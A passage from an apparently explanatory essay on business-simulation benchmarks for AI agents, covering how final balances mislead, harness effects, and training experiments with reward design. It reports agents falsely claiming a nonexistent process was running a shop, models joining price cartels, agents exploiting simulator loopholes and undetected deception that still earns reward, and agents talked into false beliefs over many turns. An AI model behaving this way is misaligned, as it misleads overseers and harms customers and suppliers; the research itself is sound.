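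The choice of scale matters most when people extend the line. A monthly gain of $822 is 41 per cent of a $2,000 balance but only 5 per cent of the $16,484 that 新智元 reported for Gemini 4 Carbon in November, so a straight line in dollars means that percentage growth is slowing. But the record also doubled in the nine months to November, which could equally be the start of a steady doubling. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $63,000. An agent would reach that figure in about August 2031 if the record grows by $822 a month, or in about April 2028 if it keeps doubling every nine months.

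The published forecast of when Chinese models will overtake Western ones is best read as a description of recent records, because it moved by two months in one summer. The charts in Petersson's talk showed Western models gaining $799 a month and Chinese models $1,047, with the Chinese models taking the lead in August 2027. By 23 September, the Western figure had risen to $822 and the forecast had moved to October 2027. Over the same period, Andon Labs' estimate of how far the Chinese models were behind fell from 131 days to 111.

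Balances can still rank models if the gaps are large enough, and they can show that an agent has passed a milestone. In this simulator, ending the year with more than $500 is meaningful because an agent that ends with less has lost money. The difference between $11,000 and $12,000 has no such meaning on its own.

### From staying at work to bargaining

The final balance also measures different skills now than it did in the first Vending-Bench. In early 2025, agents differed mostly in how long they kept trading. An agent that makes $20 a day but gives up on day 120 earns $2,400, compared with $7,300 for one that carries on all year. When many agents give up and others don't, long-term coherence explains most of the differences in their balances. Once every agent trades all year, the differences depend more on other skills. An agent that makes $40 a day then earns twice as much as one that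 makes $20.

Andon Labs recognised this change in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 took the record. It said that the best models no longer struggled with coherence and that Opus 4.6 had won by negotiating, setting good prices and building a network of suppliers. The leaderboard still describes the test as a measure of whether models can "stay coherent", and Epoch AI describes it similarly. That description remains true of the weakest models, but among the leaders the balance now depends more on what they pay for stock such as soda.

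Purchase prices could account for much of the difference between two recent models' final balances. Claude Fable 5.2 overpaid for its goods by about 40 per cent and ended with 42 per cent less than Gemini 4 Carbon. For the invented can of cola in the earlier sales example, paying $1.40 instead of $1.00 would reduce the best possible profit by 31 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the simulator's real products have different figures and Fable 5.2 had other weaknesses. Still, overpaying probably reduced its balance more than poor coherence did.

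The change in training may also explain why newer models sometimes earn less. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both made less than the older Opus 4.7, and Petersson said his team first thought the benchmark was broken. He later linked Opus 4.8's result to the removal of some training meant to develop business skills, which he said Anthropic described in the system card published with the model. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without that training. If it is right, a model can be more capable in general and still earn less on this benchmark, because the balance depends partly on a narrow skill that a developer may choose not to teach.

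### What to compare a balance with

A balance of $10,000 means little unless the reader knows what a person or another program would have earned. The easiest comparison is with a simple program that follows fixed rules. For the cola above, the program might charge twice what it paid. When it pays $1.00 a can, this rule earns 98 per cent of the highest possible profit, so an agent that priced the cola perfectly would earn only about 2 per cent more. At $1.50 a can, the rule earns only 60 per cent. Running the program for a full year would show how much of an agent's balance depends on judgment about prices. In the latest CEO-Bench results, a fixed-rule program beat every agent.

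Competent people are a more demanding comparison, but Vending-Bench has only one short human run, on its easier first version. More human runs would be affordable. At that player's pace, paying five people $30 an hour to complete a simulated year each would cost about $4,100 in total, roughly the same as five runs with Astra. The group should include people who have run a shop, and everyone should have a chance to practise. Even a small human trial can be informative, as in MerchantBench, where three beginners far outperformed the agents.

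An estimated ceiling shows how much agents could still improve, but every percentage based on it depends on the estimate's assumptions. If the best achievable result were $40,000 instead of $63,000, Gemini 4 Carbon's share of it would rise from 26 to 41 per cent. A more reliable ceiling would come from a program that reads the simulator's hidden data, including which suppliers are honest and what each customer will pay, and then plays the whole year under the normal rules. Agents could not be expected to match its result, but that result would be possible in the simulator.

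A final balance should also be reported with the cost of running the model. If the simulated dollars were real, subtracting each model's running cost would cut Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381. Andon Labs calculates these costs at list prices, without the caching discount for text the model has already processed, so real bills could be lower. The company also plots balance against cost and draws a line through the models that no other model beats on both. Opus 5.5 is not on that line because GPT-6 Sol earned more for less than a quarter of the cost.

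In a real shop, this expense can decide whether the business is viable. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, Andon Market took in $17,194 from 512 sales, while its Claude models used $15,744 worth of tokens. That was 92 per cent of revenue, before counting stock, staff or rent. The final balance can depend just as much on which costs the accounts include. Gemini's $6,000 loss at the Stockholm café excludes fixed costs, whereas most of the fall in the San Francisco shop's bank balance was rent, which the agent could not have reduced.

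A balance from one harness may reflect the harness as much as the model. Opus 5.5's income in the CoffeeBench market more than doubled when the researchers changed the harness, while the coding tools tried in CEO-Bench lowered the results. Repeating five runs each of Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in a second harness would cost about $7,000 at Andon Labs' prices. If Opus 5.5 then overtook GPT-6 Sol, its developers would have reason to examine how it uses notes and old messages before concluding that it can't bargain.

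## From a failed run to a change in training

If the kiosk agent keeps ordering lemonade too late, the cause may be its training, the harness or the simulator. The trace may not show which, but developers can find out by changing one of these at a time and rerunning the agent.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test the harness, developers keep the model and change the software around it, for example by showing the agent a list of delivery times every morning. If the agent now orders on time, the failure doesn't require new training. To test the training, they keep the harness and compare two versions of the same model that differ only in their training. To test the simulator, they change one rule, such as the delivery time, and keep everything else the same. Each comparison takes several runs.

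A failure may have more than one remedy. The table shows invented average balances for the kiosk.

| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Harness that lists delivery times | $3,000 | $3,200 |

Either change alone adds $2,000, but both together add only $2,200. Because the gains overlap, we can't meaningfully attribute half of the failure to training. The developers can choose the cheaper change, or the one that also helps with other tasks.

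*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) tested both kinds of remedy in the Beer Game, a teaching exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders up a chain for 25 weeks and pay for unsold stock and late orders. Alibaba's small model Qwen-3 4B, playing all four firms, placed very different orders from run to run even when customers' demand was identical. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not make the runs more alike, which suggests that random variation in single answers was not the only problem. A budget limit reduced the model's costs by only 3 per cent. Reinforcement learning reduced them by 40 per cent, from 1,585 to 952, and reduced the cost of the worst of 30 runs from 2,847 to 1,353. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the budget limit alone cut costs by 41 per cent, so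 the same fault can call for training in one model and a simple rule in another.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) shows how to change a rule of the simulator. In its benchmark, SMB Bench, an agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. Every business exists in three versions that look identical to the agent on the first day. In the normal version, short deliveries have no lasting effect on customers. In the customer-loss version, restaurants and caterers that receive too little order less in the following weeks. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes late and unreliable from day 21. The agent can protect customers by buying emergency local supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

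Claude Fable 5.1 extended this protection by 13.2 percentage points between days 14 and 88 in the customer-loss version, but by 25.6 points in the normal version, where no customers were leaving. The increase in the customer-loss version therefore doesn't show that it learned from departing customers. Across nine models, the average rise was only 1.5 points larger in the customer-loss version, and no single model showed a clear difference. Some agents had already protected nearly everyone by day 14, so the comparison can't rule out that they learned earlier.

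SMB Bench can also restart a finished run from any morning. Bansal and colleagues used this to find out whether missed actions mattered. They took 50 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should buy more stock after a shortage. The agents had raised their orders in only 8 of them. When the researchers replayed the cases with the orders the agents had recommended, the business gained between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of its sales, so the agents' advice was good, at least in this simulator.

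### Three failures put to the test

The table applies these comparisons to three failures that recur in business benchmarks.

| Failure | Same model, new harness | Same harness, new training | One simulator rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts | Tested, with mixed results | Indirect evidence only | Not tested directly |
| Inactivity | Tested, but other things often changed too | Tested once, with mixed results | Tested for the daily fee in Vending-Bench |
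| Trust in dishonest suppliers | Not tested separately | Not tested | Tested for unreliable suppliers, not dishonest ones |

Vending-Bench and YC-Bench tested forgetting by varying how much history the agent could see, and more history sometimes made it perform worse. The evidence about training is indirect. In SMB Bench, the harness clears the conversation every morning, so the agent depends on its notebook to keep a commitment. An untrained Qwen3.8-27B withdrew its protection from customers 5.8 times per quarter, and a trained version did so once. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread an onion order and switched protection off in 31 calls over two days, which was closer to abandoning a plan than to forgetting a fact. To isolate forgetting, researchers could give the kiosk agent a wholesaler's delivery time either 5 or 50 days before the agent needs it, and keep everything else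 the same. If the agent failed much more often after 50 days, forgetting would be the likely cause.

An agent's inactivity can look like a fault of training even when the harness contributes to it. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), agents ran an online clothes shop for a simulated year. In four of nine attempts, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a nonexistent background process was running the shop, and used the harness's scheduling tool to wait. Those attempts averaged about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the five in which the agent worked. Repeating the year without the scheduling tool would show whether the tool made the mistake more likely. Most models did better over the full year than on the benchmark's 30- to 45-day tasks, but the year-long runs also differed in harness and reasoning effort, so the improvement can't be attributed to the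 harness.

Changing a rule gave a clearer result in the first Vending-Bench, where GPT-4o mini sold no more without the daily fee. Training can reduce some forms of inactivity and create others. A version of Qwen3.5-27B that Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained in StoreBench got through more of each task than the original. But it stopped using its tools after about 12 half-day periods in 8 of 99 test runs, which the original never did. All eight runs seem to come from one task, rebuilding a neglected shop, which the researchers ran only nine times.

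Trust in dishonest suppliers is the failure with the least evidence linking it to training. Models in E-Commerce Bench shared a harness and a market but differed widely in how much they spent with fraudulent suppliers. The models themselves therefore affect this spending, but they differ in far more than what training taught them about suppliers. A better test would run the same year of Vending-Bench 2 twice, once with the usual suppliers and once with honest ones. Researchers could also add a harness rule requiring the agent to get two quotes before it pays, much like the mandatory price check in Project Vend.

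SMB Bench covers the related problem of a supplier that breaks its promises without lying. After the cheap supplier became unreliable, the trained Qwen model cut that supplier's share of its orders from 64 to 47 per cent in one business. In another, the share rose from 67 to 75 per cent, although the agent had recorded in its notes that the supplier cancelled 15 to 20 per cent of orders. The reliable suppliers there took two days to deliver, and the agent kept less than one day of stock on average, so it had too little stock to wait for them.

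### Why a simulated year is a poor lesson

Long runs give a training algorithm few examples for the computing power they use. The same 300,000 steps could cover 10,000 short tasks of 30 steps each, or 100 simulated years of 3,000 steps each. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained their model on 1,080 runs of only 7 to 15 simulated days. The same number of full Vending-Bench 2 runs would cost about $112,000 at Andon Labs' price for GPT-6 Sol, or $514,000 at its price for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer running its own model would pay less than these list prices, but the cost still limits how many complete runs it can afford.

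The other difficulty is deciding which actions deserve the credit for a result, which researchers call credit assignment. Many reinforcement-learning methods give each action a return, which adds up the rewards that follow it. The discounted return at step *t* is:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ³*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower γ gives later rewards less weight. With a discount of 0.999, a reward 3,000 steps away keeps about 5 per cent of its weight (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With 0.99, it keeps less than a ten-trillionth, so it would have almost no effect on training.

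At 12 steps a day, a typical pace in Vending-Bench 2, a discount factor of 0.999 per step halves the weight of a reward after about 58 days, and 0.99 halves it after about 6. If the only reward is the bank balance at the end of the year, an agent trained with 0.99 would learn almost nothing from what it did in the spring.

Developers can avoid this by setting γ to 1, which removes the discount. But if the only reward comes at the end, every action in a run then receives the same return, so the algorithm has to compare many runs to separate good actions from bad ones. Suppose that buying from a certain wholesaler adds $10 to the final balance, while everything else in the year makes balances vary by a standard deviation of $1,000. A researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the purchase and another 80,000 without it for the $10 difference to reach two standard errors.

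Starting all the runs from the same later morning removes much of this noise. If the balances then vary by only $50, about 200 runs of each kind are enough. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way. They restored a morning between days 60 and 85 from a leading model's old run and had Qwen continue the business four times to the end of the quarter. All four continuations had the same history and faced the same random events, so differences between them came mainly from the agent's decisions.

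### Four training experiments

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent in a simulated company, but on separate customer-service tasks instead of one long business run. The table compares their results with those of the three experiments in simulated businesses.

| Experiment | Model | Test after training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, February | GLM 4.6 | New tasks in the same company | 25.4% passed | 36.8% passed |
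| *Supply Chain Management* study, May | Qwen-3 4B | Same supply chain, new pattern of demand | Cost 1,585 | Cost 952 |
| Raghuvanshi and colleagues, October | Qwen3.5-27B | New and longer tasks in the same shop | Score 0.136 | Score 0.373 |
| Bansal and colleagues, November | Qwen3.8-27B | New business in the same simulator | Loss of $5,984 | Loss of $4,495 |

In all four, training improved the average result on situations the model had not practised. Only Mehta and colleagues tested transfer to benchmarks from other makers. Their model's score rose from 68.7 to 76.1 per cent on a test of retail customer service, and from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent on Toolathlon, which covers 32 software applications, many of them unrelated to customer service. Surge AI built the training environment and carried out the study. It did not compare the environment with a simpler one, so the experiment doesn't show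 which features of the environment produced the transfer.

None of the other three experiments tested its model in another maker's business simulator. A model trained in StoreBench might do better in Vending-Bench 2, or it might have learned only the routines of one clothes shop. A few runs of the original and trained models in Vending-Bench 2 would test this without further training.

The improvement in SMB Bench is also uncertain. The trained model lost $1,489 less per quarter than the untrained one, but the standard error of that difference was $1,133. The change in behaviour is more convincing. The trained model kept its promises to customers more consistently, and it lost more than $10,000 in only one quarter out of 12, compared with three for the untrained model. In its written reasoning, the model recognised the effects of empty shelves in about 85 per cent of cases both before and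 after training, so training seems to have changed how it used its knowledge more than what it knew.

### Longer practice

Training on short tasks can improve an agent's performance on longer ones, so longer training runs may not be the only remedy for failures that appear only after months. The StoreBench model was trained on tasks of at most 15 days and improved on tasks of 30 to 45 days. The share of runs that ended in profit rose from 3 to 72 per cent, largely because the model shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. These duties recur every day, so even a short task gives plenty of practice.

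Some of the gain comes from a limit in the harness, which stopped every run after 150 turns. The original model reached that limit in 97 of 99 test runs, on average about halfway through the task. The trained model used fewer turns per simulated day, so it got further. With a higher limit, the gap between them might be smaller.

The trained model rarely changed prices and placed even fewer orders for new stock than the original model. It passed only 3 of the 99 runs and did worse than a simple scripted checklist on all 11 tasks. Raghuvanshi and colleagues think good judgment about prices and suppliers would need longer training. Researchers could test whether the length of each run matters by training one copy of a model on many 10-day tasks and another on fewer 90-day tasks, with the same total computing power, and then testing both over a year.

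Training a model to copy successful long runs did not work in SMB Bench. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B to reproduce 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable runs by leading models. It became much better at predicting the recorded calls. But when it ran the business from day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, sometimes because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format, and it never beat the original run. The researchers suspect that the model learned to imitate the actions without a way to keep track of the business, because the public records leave out the private reasoning behind each action.

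### Rewards along the way

Intermediate rewards can show an algorithm when a run went well or badly. The simplest kind is the daily change in the value of the business. If the kiosk's value goes from $500 to $480, then $530, then $600, the daily rewards are −$20, +$50 and +$70, which add up to the total gain of $100. Because the daily rewards add up to the total gain, an agent can't earn extra reward by moving money back and forth between days. StoreBench provides a score of this kind for every period.

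The supply chain study tested four ways to assign such rewards. The one that worked best scored each weekly order by the firm's own costs from that week to the end of the game. Suppose a firm's costs in a four-week game are 50, 40, 100 and 60. With no discount on later costs, an order in the third week receives −160, since it can't have caused the costs of the first two weeks. A single score for the whole game would give every order −250.

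However, this held when all four firms shared one model that learned from everyone's experience. When each firm trained a separate model on its own costs, extreme orders remained. This matters for benchmarks in which several agents trade, because a real wholesaler usually can't train its agent on a competitor's or customer's accounts.

A badly chosen intermediate reward can make the final result worse. In early attempts, Bansal and colleagues rewarded their agent for restocking individual items well. Daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell because the purchases shared delivery fees and a limited amount of cash. An agent can similarly raise the kiosk's daily sales while losing money by pricing lemonade below cost.

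The size of a reward matters too. The simulator counts a run that crashes as a loss of $65,000. Suppose the old run lost $3,600, three new continuations lose $3,000, $6,900 and $6,900, and a fourth crashes. A common method compares each result with the average of the other three. Each $6,900 loss is about $18,000 better than that average, so training reinforces it even though it is nearly twice the old run's loss.

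Bansal and colleagues instead gave a continuation 1 point if it finished and beat the old run, and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by that average. In this example the average is 0.25, so the successful continuation receives (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = +3 and each of the others receives (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = −1. When they trained with dollar rewards, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under the 1-or-0 rule.

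The simpler rule also has a drawback. If all four continuations succeed or all four fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare, and this happened in half of the 16 groups. Raghuvanshi and colleagues had a similar problem. Their original model almost never made a profit, so its business score was always zero and they had to extend the scale below zero to rank its losses. In the interview about evaluations, Ege Erdil of Mechanize says that a task the model can't do at all is usually a poor target. A simulator that is an excellent test for leading models can therefore be too hard for training a weaker one.

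### Notes, hidden facts and honest dealing

Rewarding an agent for taking more notes would probably achieve little. In SMB Bench, agents stocked less than 60 per cent of their own written forecast in 107 of 136 cases. Across 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries, agents connected falling orders with their own mistakes in 69, and also protected all their customers within three days in only 12. It would be more useful for agents to learn to act on their notes, which the final result of the business already rewards. Bansal and colleagues trained their model with a notebook, but the comparison doesn't show how much the notebook contributed. Training one copy with a notebook and another with automatic summaries, then testing each copy with both, would separate skill with notes from general improvement.

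Training in environments with hidden facts has more support, because StoreBench and SMB Bench both conceal part of customers' demand. When a shelf is empty, for example, the sales records don't show how many people wanted the product. An agent that trusts its sales figures will order too little and see low sales again. After a long shortage, the SMB Bench model placed orders 11 per cent above an item's average before training and 18 per cent above it after training. That is a change in the right direction, but neither study trained a second copy of its model in an environment without hidden facts, so it's unclear whether the hidden facts made the practice useful.

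Developers would need many such environments to avoid teaching a model habits that suit only one shop. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) proposes having a language model write the tool results and error messages and assign the reward, so nobody has to program each environment. The study evaluated its trained models on airline and retail customer service. Running a business for a year would be harder to simulate this way, because the language model would have to keep thousands of hidden prices, stock levels and promises consistent.

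Penalties for misconduct have to be large enough to make up for the cases that the detector misses. Suppose an agent that withholds a $3.50 refund is caught one time in five. A $10 fine would cost it only $2 on average, so training would still favour withholding the money. The fine would have to exceed $17.50. If the detector never catches a certain kind of deception, no fine will discourage it, and the profit from it will still count as a success.

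StoreBench avoids part of this problem by checking the store's accounts directly. Ignoring a return leads to a fine, and the agent gets credit according to how much of the customer's money it refunded. In training, the share of returns the model handled successfully rose from 16 to 45 per cent. This supports making ordinary duties part of the score, although the model probably became more diligent rather than more honest. The result provides little evidence about cartels or lies to suppliers.

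Loopholes in a simulator are more dangerous in training than in testing, because the training algorithm rewards any trick that works. Raghuvanshi and colleagues searched 756 early runs and the simulator's code for loopholes, closed each one they found, and wrote a script that tries them all. That script now averages 0.04, while scripts that actually trade average between 0.46 and 0.76. So the known tricks no longer work, but a model in training may find others.

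### Learning during a run

An agent can also improve without any change to its weights. *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by ByteDance's research group Seed, measures this with 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, mathematics and office work. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, during which they can repeatedly submit their work and receive feedback. Claude Opus 4.8's average score across all tasks rose from 39.0 out of 100 after 2 hours to 51.3 after 12 hours.

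The researchers describe the average progress with the equation:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ ÷ (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 ÷ *t*)^β)

*S*(*t*) is the best score so far after *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time needed to reach half of *S*ₘₐₓ, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. To take invented values, if *S*ₘₐₓ were 60 points, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 one hour and β 0.7, the agent would have about 37 points after two hours and 51 after twelve, but only 54 after 24.

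The curve fits the averages closely (a mean R² of 0.998), and fitting it to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 well. Progress on individual tasks is much more irregular, with long pauses and sudden jumps. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the exact equation is less certain than the general pattern of fast early gains and slower later ones.

An agent's best score could rise during a run simply because it had more chances to be lucky. To check this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either working continuously with its files and feedback kept, or starting afresh every two hours with only the best result counted. The continuous agent scored 43.0 and the restarted one 36.1, so experience from earlier in the run helped. In a separate comparison on 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points more after twelve hours with a context of 1 million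 tokens than with 200,000, although both versions could keep notes in files.

These results don't apply directly to running a shop. *EdgeBench* counts the best result so far, so an agent loses only time when an experiment fails. In Vending-Bench, an agent that tries a bad supplier loses the money for good and has less to spend on the next attempt. Feedback is also less direct, since nobody tells a shopkeeper how much a different price would have earned. Most models in E-Commerce Bench did not even learn to repeat their best price.

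Learning of this kind lasts only as long as the context and files that hold it. If the kiosk agent discovers in March that a wholesaler delivers late, it can use that fact for the rest of the year, but a new agent in another kiosk starts without it. Changing the weights affects every later run of the model, including runs in businesses it has never seen, so it is better suited to general habits, such as checking a delivery before complaining about it. Names, prices and delivery times belong in the notebook, because they differ between businesses and go out of date.

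Training may still influence how well an agent learns during a run. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the leading models' gains in the first two hours roughly doubled with every three months of release date between September 2025 and April 2026. More of the newer models' attempts improved the result, though these models did not consistently submit more attempts. Developers changed many things between releases, so the trend doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

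### What developers have reported

Publishing a benchmark score doesn't show that a developer changed its training because of the result. The clearest sign that Anthropic takes Andon Labs' tests seriously is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and risks that accompanied the model. According to Latent Space, Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section, which described increasingly aggressive business behaviour. To document a response to that warning, Anthropic would also have to name a change in training and compare the model before and after it.

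Petersson attributes Claude Opus 4.8's lower earnings to the removal of some business training, which might also explain why the model joined fewer price cartels. This account comes closest to linking a failed run to a change in training, but it doesn't establish that the Vending-Bench results prompted Anthropic to remove the training.

For Project Vend, Anthropic's documented response was mostly a better harness, so the shop's improvement says little about training for shopkeeping.

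Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that very full contexts caused many of the early collapses, at a time when few developers trained models for long contexts. Like Anthropic, they suspect that training models to be helpful led to the giveaways in Project Vend, and they have seen newer models behave less like assistants. Both explanations fit the order of events, but neither is based on a comparison of two versions of the same model.

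The four training experiments have published changes and results, but they used open or small models, not the leading commercial ones. Even in these experiments, a better score was not enough to identify the cause of a failure. The trained model in SMB Bench still spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency supplies, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues traced much of this spending to an instruction they had written. It told the agent to hold no more stock than it could sell before the price dropped, which happened after two days for most items in that business. The agent kept 0.89 days of stock on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. Rewriting the instruction and running the same trained model again would be a sensible test before any further training.

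## Whether a public benchmark tells developers what to train

Bansal and colleagues could trace much of their agent's overspending to one of their own instructions because they had written the simulator and trained the model. The developers of leading commercial models usually see a business benchmark from outside, as a score, a write-up and perhaps some excerpts from the traces. The case for thinking that this can still help them decide what to train has four premises:

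- Developers choose training methods by what they measure.
- Short tasks miss some failures.
- Benchmarks in which an agent runs an organisation reveal these failures clearly enough for developers to choose between remedies.
- Publishing such a benchmark adds something to what developers learn from private tests.

If all four are true, a benchmark can redirect training without making any model more capable. This argument combines views from different people, and someone can hold one of them without accepting the rest. The Mechanize employees who described evaluation as a second level of optimisation believe that developers choose methods based on what they measure. The founders of Andon Labs believe that long runs reveal failures that short tests miss. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, argued in 2023 that existing benchmarks could not settle how capable agents would soon be, and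 offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for better ones. Its main concern was agreement among experts and policymakers.

### What the founders of Andon Labs claim

Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that policymakers, the public and model developers all need to know what agents can do. They said more about the public than about developers, arguing that people who think of AI as only a chatbot will find the idea of pausing its development ridiculous. They also think it is wasteful to report only the final balance and discard the rest of the run, because much of what a reader can learn is in the trace. Neither founder gave an example of a developer that changed its training because of a published result.

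They came closer to the argument in an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, where they described an agent in a real shop. The agent had about $1,600 and tried to buy five items at about $500 each. When the purchase failed, it bought three and was left with about $100. Backlund blamed training, which he thought had given models no notion of saving money for later.

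The argument depends on inferences like this one, from a failure in a business to a gap in training, but Backlund did not test it. A harness rule that no order may exceed a third of the balance would also have prevented the purchase.

### Four routes from a benchmark to a model

A benchmark might show that agents often put too much of their cash into a single order. The table lists four ways this finding could influence later models.

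| Route | What happens | Training material from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | A developer runs the simulator thousands of times and rewards high balances, or trains on published traces | The simulator or its traces |
| Building similar environments | A developer writes its own simulated shops in which cash runs short | The design |
| Choosing between methods | A developer trains two versions of a model on other material and keeps the one that budgets better in the benchmark | None |
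| Attracting attention or money | A record balance makes news, and investors or managers put more money into business agents | None |

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested training a small model only to run vending machines. He expected it to match Grok 4, then the leader on Vending-Bench, and to be safer because it could do little else. Backlund replied that the model might master Vending-Bench but fail to cope with a messier real shop. Petersson worried that developers of the most capable models might copy the method, along with any bad habits it taught. Labenz doubted that these developers would borrow much from such a narrow application, since they were already improving quickly by other means. Researchers have since trained small models in simulated businesses such as StoreBench and SMB Bench, but their work doesn't show whether the largest developers do the same.

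Hardly anyone noticed Vending-Bench for about two months after its release in February 2025, until a stranger's post about it spread widely. That summer Petersson appeared in xAI's launch broadcast for Grok 4. He said Elon Musk's reaction was roughly that it was cool that AI could make money.

Using a benchmark to choose between methods passes on very little information. If a developer picks one of eight versions of a model by its balance on the benchmark, the choice conveys at most three bits, because 2³ = 8, and the model doesn't learn any wholesaler's name or price. But 100 such choices can convey up to 300 bits, and the developer may end up with a model that suits the peculiarities of one simulator even though the model never trained on it. This is slower than training on the test and harder for outsiders to detect.

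### When the best score is itself a discovery

A record balance in Vending-Bench is useful only as information, because the profit is imaginary. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) proposes "progress-oriented" benchmarks, in which the agent works on an unsolved scientific problem, so a new best score is itself an advance.

Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 processors. The model must reach a cross-entropy loss, a measure of its average error, of 3.28 on unseen web text. At that loss, it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 per cent (*e*⁻³·²⁸). Between June 2024 and August 2025, human competitors reduced the training time from 45 minutes to just under three.

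Jin and colleagues started from the leading program and had OpenAI's o3 propose changes to it. Each new program ran in the test environment, which returned its speed, its loss and a breakdown of its running time. Better programs became the starting point for further changes. To prevent cheating, the environment supplied its own data and loss formula, whatever the program contained.

After about 900 programs, the best one took 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. Its main improvement was storing some of the model's largest tables of numbers at lower precision. Shorter searches with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the old record, by 0.4 to 1.9 seconds.

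The gain is 1.4 per cent. If it carried over to a training run that cost $100 million, it would save $1.4 million, but a trick that works in a three-minute run may not work in a much larger one. The measured gain may also be partly luck, because the winning program was chosen as the fastest of 900. Still, anyone can reuse the program, and Jin and colleagues point out that earlier improvements from the speedrun often helped language models in general.

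The speedrun produces a better way to train models, so the claim that a benchmark makes no model more capable doesn't hold for this design. A business simulator produces nothing similar unless a developer acts on the results.

### Whether developers train what they measure

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. As a compass, it shows which of two models is better, and as a certificate, it shows that a model is good enough for a particular job. A developer choosing between training methods only needs the benchmark to work as a compass.

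A benchmark can show developers which model or training method is better even when its scores misstate how well a model would perform elsewhere. Koyejo's main evidence comes from Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed almost the same. By the same reasoning, a developer could use Vending-Bench to learn which of two training methods is better without believing that either resulting model would earn $10,000 in a real shop.

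Developers could use a benchmark this way, but they also measure many other things, including what customers pay for. Koyejo cites interviews in which practitioners generally used benchmarks to compare models, but those who worked on products often thought them inadequate for important decisions. Developers may give a vending machine score little weight compared with a programming test that matters to thousands of customers.

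It is also unclear how much developers can choose which abilities improve. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on very different benchmarks rise together and offers two possible explanations. Developers may work on each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, or a general ability may raise all the scores at once. If general ability explains nearly all of the rise, agents would get better at business even if their developer ignored business benchmarks.

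Vending-Bench gives a reason not to rely on this, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7. But a drop in the score doesn't show that the developer was tracking the score.

### Which failures need a long run

Many short tests can sometimes replace a long run for finding a rare failure. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous purchase once in 3,000 steps on average, and the risk is the same at every step. One test of 30 steps will catch the failure about 1 per cent of the time. A hundred such tests will catch it at least once about 63 per cent of the time, as often as one run of 3,000 steps. The short tests are also easier to repeat and to run in parallel.

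Long runs are necessary when the risk depends on what has already happened. The founders gave The Cognitive Revolution an example from the office shop. They said Claude usually resisted when customers tried to trick it in one or two messages, but always came to believe a false story built up over ten or more. This was an impression, and they did not report a count, but a test made up of single messages would have missed the weakness. A question-and-answer test would also miss a problem Petersson described, in which a model correctly answers a direct question about whether something is illegal, then does it when someone talks it into acting.

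After a long run has exposed a failure, researchers can often reproduce it in a short test. To test for overspending without simulating a year, a developer could give the agent $1,600, offer it five items at $500 each and see what it does, then repeat this a thousand times with different sums and products. The results would be a far better basis for comparing two training methods than ten bank balances. The long benchmark would still be useful, but mainly for discovering failures, which is a smaller role than it has in the argument.

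The most realistic tests are suited to discovering failures. An Epoch AI writer's favourite attempt to test whether AI can do a whole job is the Stockholm café. Epoch AI expects more work of this type, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks. A case study can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of, even if it is a poor way to compare models.

### From a trace to a remedy

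The hardest premise to defend is that business benchmarks help developers choose between remedies. Final balances are noisy, and a failure may come from the harness. Even a large, real difference in scores can mislead developers.

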